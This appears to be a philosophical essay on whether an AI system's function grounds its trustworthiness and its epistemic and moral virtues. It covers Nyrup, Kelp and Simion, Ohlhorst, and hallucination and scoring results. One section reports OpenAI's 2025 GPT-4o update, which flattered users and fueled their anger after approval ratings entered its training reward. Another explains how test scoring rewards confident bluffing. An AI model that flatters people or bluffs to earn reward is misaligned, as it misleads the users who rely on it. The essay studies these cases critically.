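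This seems correct, but Carter's complaint was presumably about whether the recommender is trustworthy overall. Kelp and Simion distinguish two kinds of overall judgment. We can say that George is trustworthy, or that he is a trustworthy babysitter, which specifies a role. They take "trustworthy AI" to be a judgment of the second kind, and such judgments need not depend on morality. A gang member's readiness to kill on his boss's orders counts toward his being a trustworthy gang member, however abhorrent the killing is.

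But the gang member is trustworthy from his boss's point of view, while his victims have no reason to trust him. With the recommender, the company is in the boss's position. Nyrup was asking whether the people a system exploits should trust it, and the example gives them no reason to.

"Artificial intelligence" also isn't a role in the way "babysitter" is. A babysitter has tasks, such as watching and feeding the children, but being an AI system comes with no tasks. Kelp and Simion need a narrower role, such as "video recommender", and then whether the system counts as trustworthy depends on how we describe the job. A system may be excellent at keeping people watching but poor at finding videos they will be glad they watched.

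The other kind of overall judgment might serve them better. When someone calls a system trustworthy without qualification, Simion and Kelp let the speaker's practical interests determine which tasks matter. A mother who asks whether the recommender is trustworthy may want to know whether it will mislead her son. If not misleading him counts as a relevant task, she can conclude that the recommender isn't trustworthy, even though it excels at keeping him watching.

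But it is unclear whether failing to do a task can count against a system that has no obligation to do it. Kelp and Simion say that a recommender without the relevant functions is, trivially, not disposed to comply with the relevant norms. Simion and Willard-Kyle, by contrast, treat someone without an obligation as trivially trustworthy. The two views rank Nyrup's two recommenders differently. On Kelp and Simion's view, the recommender built only for attention fails completely with regard to polarization, and the other does somewhat better, as Nyrup wants. On Simion and Willard-Kyle's view, the recommender built only for attention still ranks higher, because it has no obligation regarding polarization.

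The reply creates a problem even if we accept Kelp and Simion's version. Simion and Kelp presented their account as an explanation of why official guidelines for trustworthy AI mention safety and justice. Nyrup suggests that the people who write such guidelines want the public to trust AI systems only when it would be morally good to do so. If a system can be trustworthy while misleading the public or treating minorities badly, Simion and Kelp have explained a different notion from the one in the guidelines.

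### Obligations that come with a role

Nyrup keeps the idea that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations, but denies that an AI system's obligations come from its functions. In his alternative, "modest anthropocentrism", they come from the norms that *should* govern the system's role in a social practice, taking into account how the system changes that practice. The view is anthropocentric because these obligations resemble those of people in similar roles, and modest because a system can have them without being conscious or morally responsible.

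He adopts the philosopher Sally Haslanger's idea of a social practice, which is roughly a pattern of learned behavior in which shared meanings let people coordinate and hold each other accountable. In medicine, the words "the biopsy came back positive" count as a diagnosis only if the right sort of person says them in the right setting. The speaker then needs adequate evidence, and the patient gains access to treatment.

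An AI system takes part in a practice if its task serves the same function as one of the practice's meaningful actions, or if the system contributes to what the participants do. By this test, a program that diagnoses cancer on its own and one that advises a doctor both take part in medical diagnosis.

To find the system's obligations, we ask which norms would best allow the practice to achieve its social function. Diagnosis has several functions. It guides the use of medical resources, and it excuses sick people from some of their usual duties. It also supports patients' autonomy, since people who understand their illness can give informed consent to treatment and plan their lives. Consider two hospitals that use the same tumor detector, which gives no explanations:

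1. At the first hospital, doctors understand each patient's condition well enough to explain it. The detector doesn't weaken the practice, so it has no obligation to explain anything.
2. At the second, doctors have relied on the detector for so long that they have lost this understanding. Patients can no longer get an explanation from anyone, so the detector ought to provide one.

Simion and Kelp are more lenient toward diagnostic programs because they think patients wouldn't understand the explanations anyway. Nyrup's treatment is better here because it considers the doctors, who could understand an explanation and put it into simpler words.

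However, it is odd for Nyrup to conclude that the second hospital's detector has become less trustworthy because the doctors stopped thinking for themselves. We might instead say that the hospital ought to train its doctors properly, and that the detector has no new obligation. Either changing the detector or training the doctors would restore the patients' understanding, and Nyrup's principle doesn't determine which the practice should do.

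His account does give a better result for program A. If a human loan officer misjudged 30% of minority applicants and only 5% of the others, we would expect the bank to do something about it, no matter how accurate the officer was on average. A program that takes over the officer's role would presumably have to meet the same standard, regardless of why such programs have stayed on the market.

Kelp and Simion doubt that the account helps with the recommender. They say that the recommender's social function is to recommend watchable content, and that it could do this perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories. Their objection depends on too narrow a description of recommending. People usually try to recommend something the other person will be glad to have seen, and a friend who recommends lies because they are gripping is recommending badly.

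Nyrup himself raises the more serious difficulty that many existing practices partly serve unjust ends. If lending has long worked to keep some groups poor, a program that helps it do so shouldn't count as trustworthy. He tentatively suggests building a moral standard into the definition of a social practice, so that a practice must benefit everyone or let people hold each other accountable in appropriate ways. Kelp and Simion reply that what happens on YouTube might then not be a social practice. The recommender would have no obligations arising from one, so it could not violate any.

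That reply succeeds against the suggested definition, but Nyrup could treat the moral standard as a test of whether a practice is *good*. A diseased heart is still a heart, even though it doesn't do all that a heart should. Similarly, an unjust lending system could still be a practice, and the norms that should govern it would be those of a fairer one. Nyrup would then need an account of which practices are just, and he admits he hasn't worked out the details.

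Kelp and Simion also consider a version on which AI systems are subject to moral norms because they play human-like roles. They object that machines took over human roles in factories long ago, and that applying moral norms to those machines is implausible. But they already use "ought" in a sense that applies to hearts. In that sense, it isn't strange to say that a welding robot ought to stop when somebody steps in front of it, and the reason it ought to stop is a moral one.

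They accept that there are moral norms in this area but apply them to people. If a recommender promotes conspiracy theories, that is a reason for us to use it carefully, change it or stop using it, but they deny that it makes the recommender any less trustworthy. For many practical purposes, the two sides would therefore give the same advice about a harmful recommender, but they disagree about whether the harm counts against its trustworthiness or only against using it.

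### An update that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. By April 27, the company had seen that the model was not behaving as intended, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version. The updated model was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

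The designers did not intend this. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI says it designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values, with the goal of helping people explore ideas and make decisions. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

The process that produced the update rewarded something else, users' approval. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward in training. OpenAI notes that such ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI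 released the update because of the users' response.

Under Simion and Kelp's override rule, history beats design when the two conflict. They conflict here whenever somebody proposes a bad plan, since a model can't both flatter the person and give honest help. What the rule implies depends on which history we consider:

| History that counts | What explains success | What the rule implies about flattery |
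| --- | --- | --- |
| Training of the update | Answers that earned rewards, including users' approval | The model ought to flatter people where flattery earned the rewards |
| The decision to release it | Users in the trial liked it | The model ought to please people, by flattery if necessary |
| Chatbots in general | Useful answers, let us suppose | Flattery that makes answers less useful is a malfunction |

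The rule gives an unacceptable result on the first two histories. It implies that the flattering version met its most important obligation and that OpenAI replaced it with a less trustworthy version.

Simion and Kelp have a reasonable way to avoid this. OpenAI withdrew the update after only a few days because of the flattery, so the flattery doesn't help explain why such chatbots continue to exist. Users may have liked it, but it probably didn't do them the good that the condition of benefit requires. So the relevant history is presumably that of chatbots in general, and the etiological norm based on that history matches the designers' plan.

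But this answer depends on how quickly OpenAI noticed. Suppose nobody at the company had objected, users had gone on enjoying the flattery for two years, and competitors had copied it. Flattery would then help explain why such chatbots exist, and only the condition of benefit could keep it from becoming their function. If enjoyment counts as a benefit, the override rule would require an honest chatbot to start flattering people.

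The episode also counts against one of Simion and Kelp's reasons for the rule, which is that later designs tend to adopt the etiological norms. OpenAI changed its selection process to fit the design, rather than adding flattery to the design. It decided to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and to test for sycophancy before releasing a model.

On Nyrup's account, we can judge the update without a long history. OpenAI reports that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A friend or counselor who gives such advice ought to say when a plan is bad, even if the listener would rather hear praise. If ChatGPT has taken on that role, the update broke this norm from its first day, even though OpenAI says personal advice hadn't been a primary focus.

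It is harder to say how strict the norm should be for a machine. Someone whose friend is too agreeable can usually ask another friend. When OpenAI released the update, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and many of them may have had the same flattering adviser. Since Nyrup asks us to consider how a system changes the practice it becomes part of, his account could require more candor from ChatGPT than we expect from a friend.

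## Can functions ground epistemic virtues in AI systems?

Virtue epistemologists study what makes someone good at getting the facts right, and they evaluate a belief by the qualities of the person who holds it, such as sharp eyesight or carelessness. An epistemic virtue is an excellent disposition with regard to truth, knowledge or inquiry. Ohlhorst thinks AI systems can have epistemic virtues, and a system's function might explain why one of its dispositions counts as excellent.

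### Perfect pitch and curiosity

Virtue epistemologists divide into reliabilists and responsibilists. Reliabilists call a capacity a virtue if it reliably delivers something good, usually true beliefs in the epistemic case. *Dual Virtues for AI Systems?*, the abstract of a talk by Ohlhorst, gives perfect pitch and facial recognition as examples. For responsibilists, a virtue is an excellence of character, such as curiosity or humility, and it requires good motivation. A curious person has to care about the truth, which someone with perfect pitch need not do. Some responsibilists add that the motivation has to succeed, since it would be odd to praise someone's curiosity if she never found anything out.

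Many philosophers see no need to choose between the camps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* mentions the argument that we sometimes need courage and perseverance, as well as good eyes and a good memory, to explain how somebody came to know something.

Ohlhorst calls this difference a virtue's *mode*, and he classifies virtues in two further ways. A virtue's *domain* can be moral, epistemic, aesthetic or practical. Its *norm* is whatever makes the disposition excellent, and he lists six possibilities. Suppose a language model says "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer. Each norm gives a different reason to call this a virtue:

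| Norm | Why admitting ignorance would be a virtue |
| --- | --- |
| Virtue-first | Humility is a basic excellence that needs no further explanation |
| Exemplarist | People we admire, such as great scientists, admit ignorance |
| Energetic | The model's own capacity to judge its answers is working excellently |
| Platonist | It serves a value outside the model, such as truth |
| Eudaimonist | It helps the model to flourish |
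| Relational | It helps the model's community to flourish |

Ohlhorst doubts that current AI systems can flourish, so the eudaimonist reason is the hardest to apply. Four domains, six norms and two modes make 48 combinations. In his survey, proposals for AI cover only 16 of them, and just two concern epistemic virtue. He considers this a serious oversight because people use AI mostly for epistemic and aesthetic purposes.

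### Three theories of good belief

Each family of theories about function has a counterpart in epistemology. Peter Graham's theory of entitlement is etiological. According to *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012), someone is entitled to a belief if the process that formed it was functioning normally and has the etiological function of forming true beliefs reliably.

Graham, in *Warrant, functions, history*, adds that the process's past success must have benefited the system that contains it. He allows any feedback mechanism to create functions, so both learning and natural selection can do so. He also distinguishes three norms. A heart meets the first if it fulfills its function by pumping blood. It meets the second if it functions normally, which means working as hearts worked when pumping blood helped preserve them. The third requires it to pump blood *because* it is functioning normally. If a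 surgeon keeps a healthy heart beating in a dish, the heart meets only the second norm. Similarly, a person can be entitled to a false belief if her eyes are working normally but the circumstances are unusual.

Alvin Plantinga's theory is about warrant, the property that turns a true belief into knowledge if the belief has enough of it. (Graham also uses the word "warrant", but for something weaker, closer to what most epistemologists call justification.) As he restates it in *Warrant*, a belief has warrant only if:

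1. properly functioning faculties produce it;
2. they do so in an environment that suits them;
3. the relevant part of their design plan aims at true belief; and
4. the plan is a good one, so that beliefs formed according to it are likely to be true.

To explain the fourth condition, Plantinga imagines an apprentice god who tries to create knowers but designs them badly, so that they constantly confuse horses with hearses. Their faculties work as the god planned, but the resulting beliefs have no warrant. Plantinga allows at the outset that evolution, rather than a conscious designer, might have supplied our own design plan. He later added that the immediate circumstances must not be misleading. For example, if you read the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours ago, you don't know what time it is.

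Ernest Sosa's theory is dispositional. He defines a competence as a disposition with its basis in the agent that would, in suitably normal conditions, make the agent's attempts succeed or at least make success very likely. He evaluates each attempt in three ways:

- It is *accurate* if it achieves its aim.
- It is *adroit* if it manifests competence.
- It is *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit.

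If a gust of wind blows a skilled archer's arrow off course and a second gust blows it back into the bullseye, her shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. For Sosa, knowledge is apt belief. An attempt doesn't have to be intentional, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a heartbeat.

### One correct answer

Suppose someone asks a language model when London's first underground railway opened, and it correctly answers 1863. The model gets 95% of questions about well-documented dates right, and the company that built it wanted true answers. But the company later trained it using judges who never looked anything up and preferred whichever answer sounded more confident. All three theories are about beliefs, so we will treat the answer as the model's counterpart of a belief.

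On Graham's theory, it is doubtful that the model's answer, that the railway opened in 1863, is warranted. Training preserved the process behind the answer because its outputs matched human texts and pleased the judges. If every book had misprinted the date as 1864, training would have preserved that answer equally well. A defender of the model could reply that the books give the date as 1863 because the railway opened that year, so the truth is part of the explanation for why training preserved the process.

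Graham also requires a function to provide a benefit. He added this condition because of a case in which clay crystals build dams in streams and so produce more crystals. He denies that the crystals are *for* building dams, because neither the crystals nor the dams have a good of their own. It is no easier to say what is good for a language model than for a crystal, so the benefit would probably have to go to a larger system that includes the model's users.

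Plantinga's theory gives a better result if the company's overall intention counts. The designers aimed at truth, and the model is reliable about dates. But his third condition concerns the part of the plan that governs this answer. Nobody planned how the model would store dates, and the judges' rewards favored confidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* describes an argument by Plantinga and Kenneth Boyce that a belief isn't knowledge if it reaches the truth in a way that is accidental relative to the design plan. If the plan includes only what the judges rewarded, the correct date looks accidental in this way.

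Sosa's theory is the most favorable to the model. The model has an internal disposition that makes correct answers about such dates likely, and this disposition explains the correct answer. It makes no difference how the model acquired it. But an attempt can be accurate only if it has an aim. The answer was apt if the aim was to give a true answer. If the aim was to continue the conversation plausibly, the model succeeded, but the answer's truth was a by-product. The model's dispositions don't settle which aim it had. A heartbeat's aim is presumably the heart's function, so a dispositional theory of competence may still need another theory to supply the aim.

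The verdicts also differ when the world has changed since training. Suppose a model learned from 2024 texts that a woman was mayor of a town. She lost the office in 2025 and won it back in 2026. The model has no information about either election, but when someone asks who the mayor is, it correctly names her. For simplicity, assume that its training selected for true answers and that its users benefited.

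| Correct answer | Graham | Plantinga | Sosa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The railway opened in 1863 | Entitled only if truth helps to explain why the process persisted, and the right system benefited | Warranted if the company's overall aim counts | Apt if the answer aimed at truth |
| The woman is mayor | Entitled, since the process worked normally | Not knowledge, since the circumstances are misleading | Accurate but not apt |

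The disagreement in the second row is smaller than it seems, because Graham is describing justification, which people can have for beliefs that are false or true only by luck, while Plantinga and Sosa are describing knowledge. The dispute in the first row is deeper. Two models could give the same answers for the same internal reasons and still differ in entitlement or warrant because of how they came about.

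### An excellence nobody uses

Ohlhorst thinks that, of his six norms, the energetic one has the most potential for AI. An agent has an energetic virtue if its capacities, whatever they are, are disposed to work excellently. The capacities don't have to be used. He therefore counts the unused mineral classifier as virtuous, because it would identify minerals excellently if someone asked it to.

Graham would deny that the classifier's outputs carry entitlement, since its skill with minerals has never benefited anyone, and so no benefit can explain why the skill persists. The outputs also lack warrant on Plantinga's theory, because no part of the classifier's design plan aims at the truth about minerals. Sosa could credit the classifier with a competence even though it has never made an attempt.

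The energetic norm needs a standard of excellence. Suppose a tiny network identifies 30% of minerals correctly, and no network of its size could do better. Its capacities are working as well as they can, but it is still bad at identifying minerals. Ohlhorst can exclude this case because he favors virtues that are reliabilist as well as energetic, and a system that is usually wrong isn't reliable.

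Requiring reliability doesn't exclude enough, though. Even a system's pointless sorting of photographs delivers truths about which photographs it sorts together. Ohlhorst could answer that these truths, unlike truths about minerals, aren't worth having. That seems right, but the excellence would then depend on the value of what the system delivers, which would make the virtue Platonist rather than energetic in his own classification.

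### Fluent text or true answers

Ohlhorst rates ChatGPT much lower as a knower than the mineral classifier. He argues that large language models aim to reproduce the linguistic patterns in their training data, and are accurate only to the extent that the data are accurate and plausible sentences happen to be true. He grants them a practical virtue, skill at producing text, but considers them epistemically unreliable. Carter made a similar claim about ChatGPT in 2023.

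Ohlhorst also complains that these models' true statements aren't *safe*, meaning that a model might have made the same statement even if it were false. This complaint fits badly with his recommendation of Sosa's theory for AI. Sosa holds that a shot can be apt even if the archer might easily have missed, and that we can know something even if we might easily have been wrong. Anyone who accepts this needs a reason other than lack of safety to deny that a language model knows things.

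As a description of the first stage of training, the fluency claim is largely correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model trained to match a body of text can be expected to produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the text is true. (Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.) They compare writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. For the second task, they imagine a test in which half the answers are valid and half are random errors. In simplified form, their result is:

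(share of outputs that are false) ≥ 2 × (share of answers the model misjudges) − (corrections)

The corrections are small if there are far more wrong answers than right ones and the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur. Birthdays meet the first condition because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the model can't do better than chance at judging whether a date is right for that person, so it misjudges about half the answers. The formula then implies that almost every date it produces for such people will be false. Kalai and colleagues also relate errors to how often a fact appears in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays there appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

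But this result covers only a model that closely matches its training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to all others would never make an error, though it would predict text terribly. Later training can bring a language model closer to answering this way, since that training rewards correctness as well as fluency.

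Models' performance has also changed. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Spelling out the word seems to explain why R1 got the answer right, which is what Sosa requires for aptness. It is no longer a good description to say, as Ohlhorst did, that machine learning models don't reason in any way and so solve problems only by luck or because the training data contain the response.

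There are also figures for factual questions. SimpleQA is a set of such questions on which a model should give as many correct answers and as few incorrect ones as possible, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of its models:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
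| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

For every hundred cases, the newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 48 and got 22 right, or 46% of its answers. The older model answered 99 and got 24 right, or 24%. So the newer model gave slightly fewer correct answers but was much more reliable when it answered, though still wrong more often than right. Both models date from 2025, and more recent ones may do better.

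Training still rewards fluency, among other things. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that reward models, the programs that stand in for human judges during training, inherit people's preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. For the models of 2025 and 2026, it is more accurate to say that training selects for both fluency and truth, in proportions that vary with the topic and the company, than to say that language models aim at fluent text, which was a reasonable description in 2023.

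### What a guess is worth

Even a grading scheme that ignores fluency can encourage bluffing. Kalai and colleagues blame the usual way of scoring tests, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance.

Suppose a model is 20% confident that its best guess is right. Its average score for guessing is:

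- 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 if errors cost nothing; and
- 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 if an error costs one point.

"I don't know" scores 0 in both cases, so the model should guess under the first scheme and abstain under the second. More generally, if its confidence is *p* and an error costs *k* points, its average score is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). Kalai and colleagues suggest that test designers pick a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the question, and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*):

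| Cost of an error | Average score of a 20% guess | Answer if confidence is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | 90% |

(They print a cost of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

If scoring doesn't penalize errors, a developer who keeps the best-scoring model will tend to keep one that always gives its most likely answer. This disposition differs from fluency, because working out which answer is most likely takes knowledge, but it also differs from reliability. In Graham's terms, this scoring scheme could give a model the function of producing as many true answers as possible, while entitlement requires the function of producing them *reliably*. Penalizing errors also selects for the ability to tell which of one's answers are likely to be right.

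Penalizing errors can also select for systems that don't answer. If errors carry no penalty, o4-mini scores 24 points per hundred questions on SimpleQA and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22. If each error loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. A program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0 under this penalty and beat them both.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the question should state the confidence threshold, because a single model can then do best at every threshold by answering only when it is confident enough. They call this *behavioral calibration* and leave open whether existing models have it. In May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

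If one of those dates had been right, it would have been accurate but not apt. *Knowledge-First Epistemology* supports a similar verdict on etiological grounds, because it bases epistemic norms on the function of generating knowledge, which a lucky guess doesn't fulfill. "I don't know" might have been the better performance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sosa holds that someone who suspends judgment because the evidence is inconclusive can manifest a competence, the ability to recognize that she isn't in a position to know. A model that abstains for this reason could exercise an epistemic virtue without answering the question.

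Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and don't report an experiment that trains similar models under different grading schemes, so we can't tell how much of the bluffing is due to the tests. Preference training could produce confident guesses even if every test penalized them.

### Good tools and good knowers

One might object that reliability without understanding or control makes something a good tool, as it does a thermometer, and that calling this reliability an intellectual virtue only adds praise. Ohlhorst partly agrees, saying that the virtues of current systems are more like a knife's than a knight's, because they serve narrow purposes and the systems can't develop them on their own.

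According to *Dual Virtues for AI Systems?*, a knower with only reliabilist virtues receives information passively and can't go beyond the contexts where its faculties are reliable. A knower with only responsibilist virtues would be very inefficient, since it would have to sort through raw perceptual data before it could think about anything else. Ohlhorst infers that a competent AI system needs both kinds.

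Van Eyghen (2025), in *AI algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*, considers what follows if we understand intellectual virtues "functionally", in terms of behavior that resembles that of virtuous people. He argues that algorithms can then probably surpass us in unbiased perception and non-stereotypical thinking, and therefore in visual accuracy and fairness. He expects people to keep their lead in creativity and intellectual autonomy. The claim about fairness is best read as being about what algorithms could achieve, because a credit-scoring program that treats a minority as noise isn't fair.

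Defining virtues by behavior also removes the difference between the two camps. Two hypothetical models say "I don't know" in exactly the same cases, one because a penalty shaped its training and the other because it cares about not misleading people. Responsibilists would call only the second model humble, but both are humble under a behavioral definition.

If the objection is only about control, it would also rule out perfect pitch, which reliabilists count as a virtue even though people who have it don't control it and usually can't explain how it works. The objection is stronger if it concerns credit. Many virtue epistemologists think knowledge is an achievement that the knower deserves credit for. We credit a pianist for naming a note correctly, but we credit a thermometer's maker when it gives the right temperature.

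Ohlhorst hopes to narrow this gap with Sosa's *auxiliary* competences, which put a knower in a position to discover truths but don't deliver truths themselves. Curiosity might lead someone to climb a mountain, and from the top she can see things she couldn't see before. Ohlhorst's artificial example is a plugin that made ChatGPT check its answers against Wikipedia. He describes it as a kind of habit that makes the system more reliable, though it involves no agency.

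The engineers who added the plugin seem to deserve most of the credit for that habit. A model would deserve more of the credit if it worked out for itself which of its answers needed checking, and abstained when the search found nothing. The user of a thermometer has to notice when conditions are unsuitable, but this model would detect some unsuitable conditions itself. Under the usual grading, however, it would lose points for abstaining, because a guess after a failed search still scores higher on average than "I don't know".

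## Can functions ground moral virtues in AI systems?

Aristotle thought that we can reason about a good human being much as we reason about a good knife, and that this shows us what moral virtue is, even though a good knife doesn't have a good character. If he was right, similar reasoning might apply to machines, whose functions are often easier to identify than ours.

### Aristotle's function argument

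In the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks what the best human life consists of. His answer, in chapter 7, goes roughly as follows:

1. Anything with a function does well by performing that function well. A good flute player is one who plays the flute well.
2. Human beings have a function. Carpenters and shoemakers have one, and so do eyes and hands, so it would be odd if a human being had none.
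3. This function must be distinctive of human beings. It can't be growth, which we share with plants, or perception, which we share with animals.
4. What remains is activity guided by reason.
5. Performing a function well means performing it with the excellences that belong to it.
6. So the human good is rational activity that displays the human excellences, or virtues.

The Greek word for virtue, *aretē*, also applies to tools. Sharpness is the *aretē* of a knife because a knife is for cutting. *EudAImonia* explains that a good hammer and a good human must meet different conditions because they have different ends and capacities.

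Step 2 is easy to doubt. Carpenters have a function because other people need tables, and eyes have one because they serve a body, but it is unclear what a human being as such would be for. The step is easier to defend for machines, since people build them for a purpose.

The last step of Aristotle's argument, from function to moral virtue, is harder to apply to machines than the earlier steps. In the ordinary sense, reasoning well includes planning a robbery well. Aristotle avoids this result by distinguishing cleverness, which finds the means to any goal, from practical wisdom (*phronēsis*), which also requires good goals. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, describe practical wisdom as the intellectual power to discern what to do in a particular situation. Full moral virtue combines it with good character, which includes appropriate emotions and a desire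 to act well. Aristotle can derive moral virtue from function only because he thinks performing the human function well includes wanting the right things, and performing a machine's function well may not.

### Virtues for trucks and childcare robots

Kari Coleman applied the idea of *aretē* to machines in *Android Arete* (2001). In this approach, an artificial agent's virtues are whatever traits help it carry out its function. In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022), Stenseke points out that a self-driving truck and a companion robot for children would then have different virtues. The robot might need patience with a crying child, a trait that would not help the truck carry out its function.

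According to Ohlhorst, Coleman expects most of a machine's virtues to be practical ones that serve its users' goals. She also gives machines a moral aim, to maximize human well-being, but she doesn't derive it from what machines are. She thinks that AI systems can't be subjects of moral value, which leaves only human well-being for their virtues to aim at.

### A hundred agents and four bridges

Stenseke turned the approach into a simulation. A hundred agents live on a central island, and food grows on one of four islands around it. Each day every agent crosses a bridge to look for food, with a 10% chance of falling into the water. A fallen agent drowns unless another agent on the same bridge rescues it, and a failed rescue drowns both. Agents can also starve. New agents replace the dead and usually inherit the average traits of two others.

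Each agent has three traits, with values between −1 and +1. Honesty determines whether it tells others where the food is, generosity whether it gives food to beggars, and courage whether it attempts a rescue. After each such choice, the program strengthens or weakens the trait depending on whether the agent's flourishing score went up or down.

Stenseke decides what raises the score. In one version, agents gain by looking after themselves. In another, they gain when others praise them and lose when others blame them. A hybrid version combines selfish and selfless rewards. Agents in some runs can also copy the traits of a higher-scoring agent, which serves as their moral exemplar. Here are the average death rates over ten runs of 1,000 days:

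| What raises the score | No copying | Copying exemplars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No score and no learning | 2.45 | – |
| Looking after oneself | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise without blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless rewards | 1.84 | 1.80 |

(These figures are deaths per day divided by five, so 3.04 means about 15 deaths a day.)

The hybrid did best, and selfish agents did worst because they never rescued anyone or shared food. Copying made the selfish population even worse off. The program picks exemplars by their scores, so the other agents presumably copied the most successfully selfish ones.

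Praise helped surprisingly little, and Stenseke's explanation is partly that it encouraged recklessness. The rules for rescues show how this works. Let *s* be the strength of the current, a random number between −1 and +1. A rescue succeeds with probability (1 − *s*)/2, and a failure kills two agents, so the expected number of deaths from an attempt is:

2 × [1 − (1 − *s*)/2] = 1 + *s*

Ignoring the fallen agent costs one life. A rescue attempt therefore saves lives on average only if *s* is below 0. Agents attempt a rescue whenever their courage is greater than *s*, so the best value for courage is 0. If somebody is always there to ask, the averages are:

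| Courage | Deaths per fall |
| --- | --- |
| −1 (always ignores) | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.75 |
| +1 (always attempts) | 1.00 |

In this world, as many members drown in a population of heroes as in a population of cowards. This illustrates Aristotle's view that courage lies between cowardice and recklessness.

However, we can't tell from the agents' own scores that 0 is the right value. We learn this by counting deaths, which Stenseke notes is possible only for the system as a whole. He also admits that a low death rate leaves out values such as equality, freedom and justice. Ohlhorst adds that the score comes from outside the agents, because nothing in their nature makes praise or self-interest good for them.

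If the selfish agents' function is to maximize their score, they learn to perform it well. Stenseke says they become virtuous only in the sense that they learn to maximize their selfish behavior, and he calls the idea of flourishing behind this "rather inappropriate". His objection is reasonable, but his theory of virtue gives no basis for it, because it defines virtues by whatever score the designer chose.

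### The good thief

Aristotle mentions in the *Metaphysics* that we sometimes speak of a good thief. A good thief is quiet, patient and observant, and these excellences make the thief more harmful.

Suppose a gang builds a program to find people who are likely to fall for fraud. It detects loneliness and confusion in recorded phone calls with great accuracy. Finding these people is its function on both design and etiological accounts, since its designers intended it to do this and the gang keeps it because it succeeds. It performs this function excellently, but nobody would call it morally good.

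A clinic could use an identical copy of the program to screen callers for dementia, and the same sensitivity to confusion would then be welcome. The moral difference between the two copies seems to depend on what people do with them, so we can't solve the problem by finding a hidden defect in the program.

One possible solution is Julia Driver's theory of virtue. As Ohlhorst presents it, whether a trait is a virtue depends only on whether it delivers good outcomes. On this view, the gang's copy has no virtue because it leads to people losing their savings, while the clinic's copy may have one because it leads to early treatment.

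This gives the right verdicts, but functions no longer contribute to them. If the police seized the gang's program and used it to warn likely victims, its sensitivity would become a virtue before anyone had a theory about whether its function had changed. The verdicts also depend heavily on the surroundings. In Stenseke's simulation, an agent with a courage of 0.8 attempts a rescue whether *s* is −0.5 or 0.5, but the attempt loses half a life on average in the weaker current and one and a half in the stronger one. The same trait would be a virtue on a calm coast and a vice on a rough one. A consequentialist can accept this, but it makes virtue a poor description of the agent.

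We also need to determine which traits can be virtues at all. A smoke alarm's disposition to sound when it detects smoke has excellent consequences. If we don't count this disposition as a virtue because a smoke alarm has no character, we need to know what would give a machine a character.

Another repair keeps functions but counts only morally acceptable ones. Defrauding people isn't an acceptable function, so being good at it isn't a virtue. Morality would then determine which jobs are worth doing, and the function would determine which traits the job requires, which is a sensible division for designers. A truck and a childcare robot could both serve good ends while needing different traits.

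But a machine can perform an acceptable function in an unacceptable way. Suppose the childcare robot's function is to keep children calm and safe, and it does this by telling them that their parents will leave if they cry. We could write a ban on such threats into the function, or appeal to norms that should govern childcare, as Nyrup does for social practices. In either case, we would be using a moral judgment about how to treat children to decide what the robot's function ought to include, so the function can't be the source of that judgment.

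Roles make some moral difference. Stenseke describes a model for automated vehicles, by Sarah Thornton and colleagues, in which an ambulance carrying a dying patient may run a red light. The ambulance's job explains why it may run the light when a delivery van may not. But the job has this effect because saving the patient matters more than obeying the signal, and a getaway car's job gives it no such permission.

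### Acting for the right reasons

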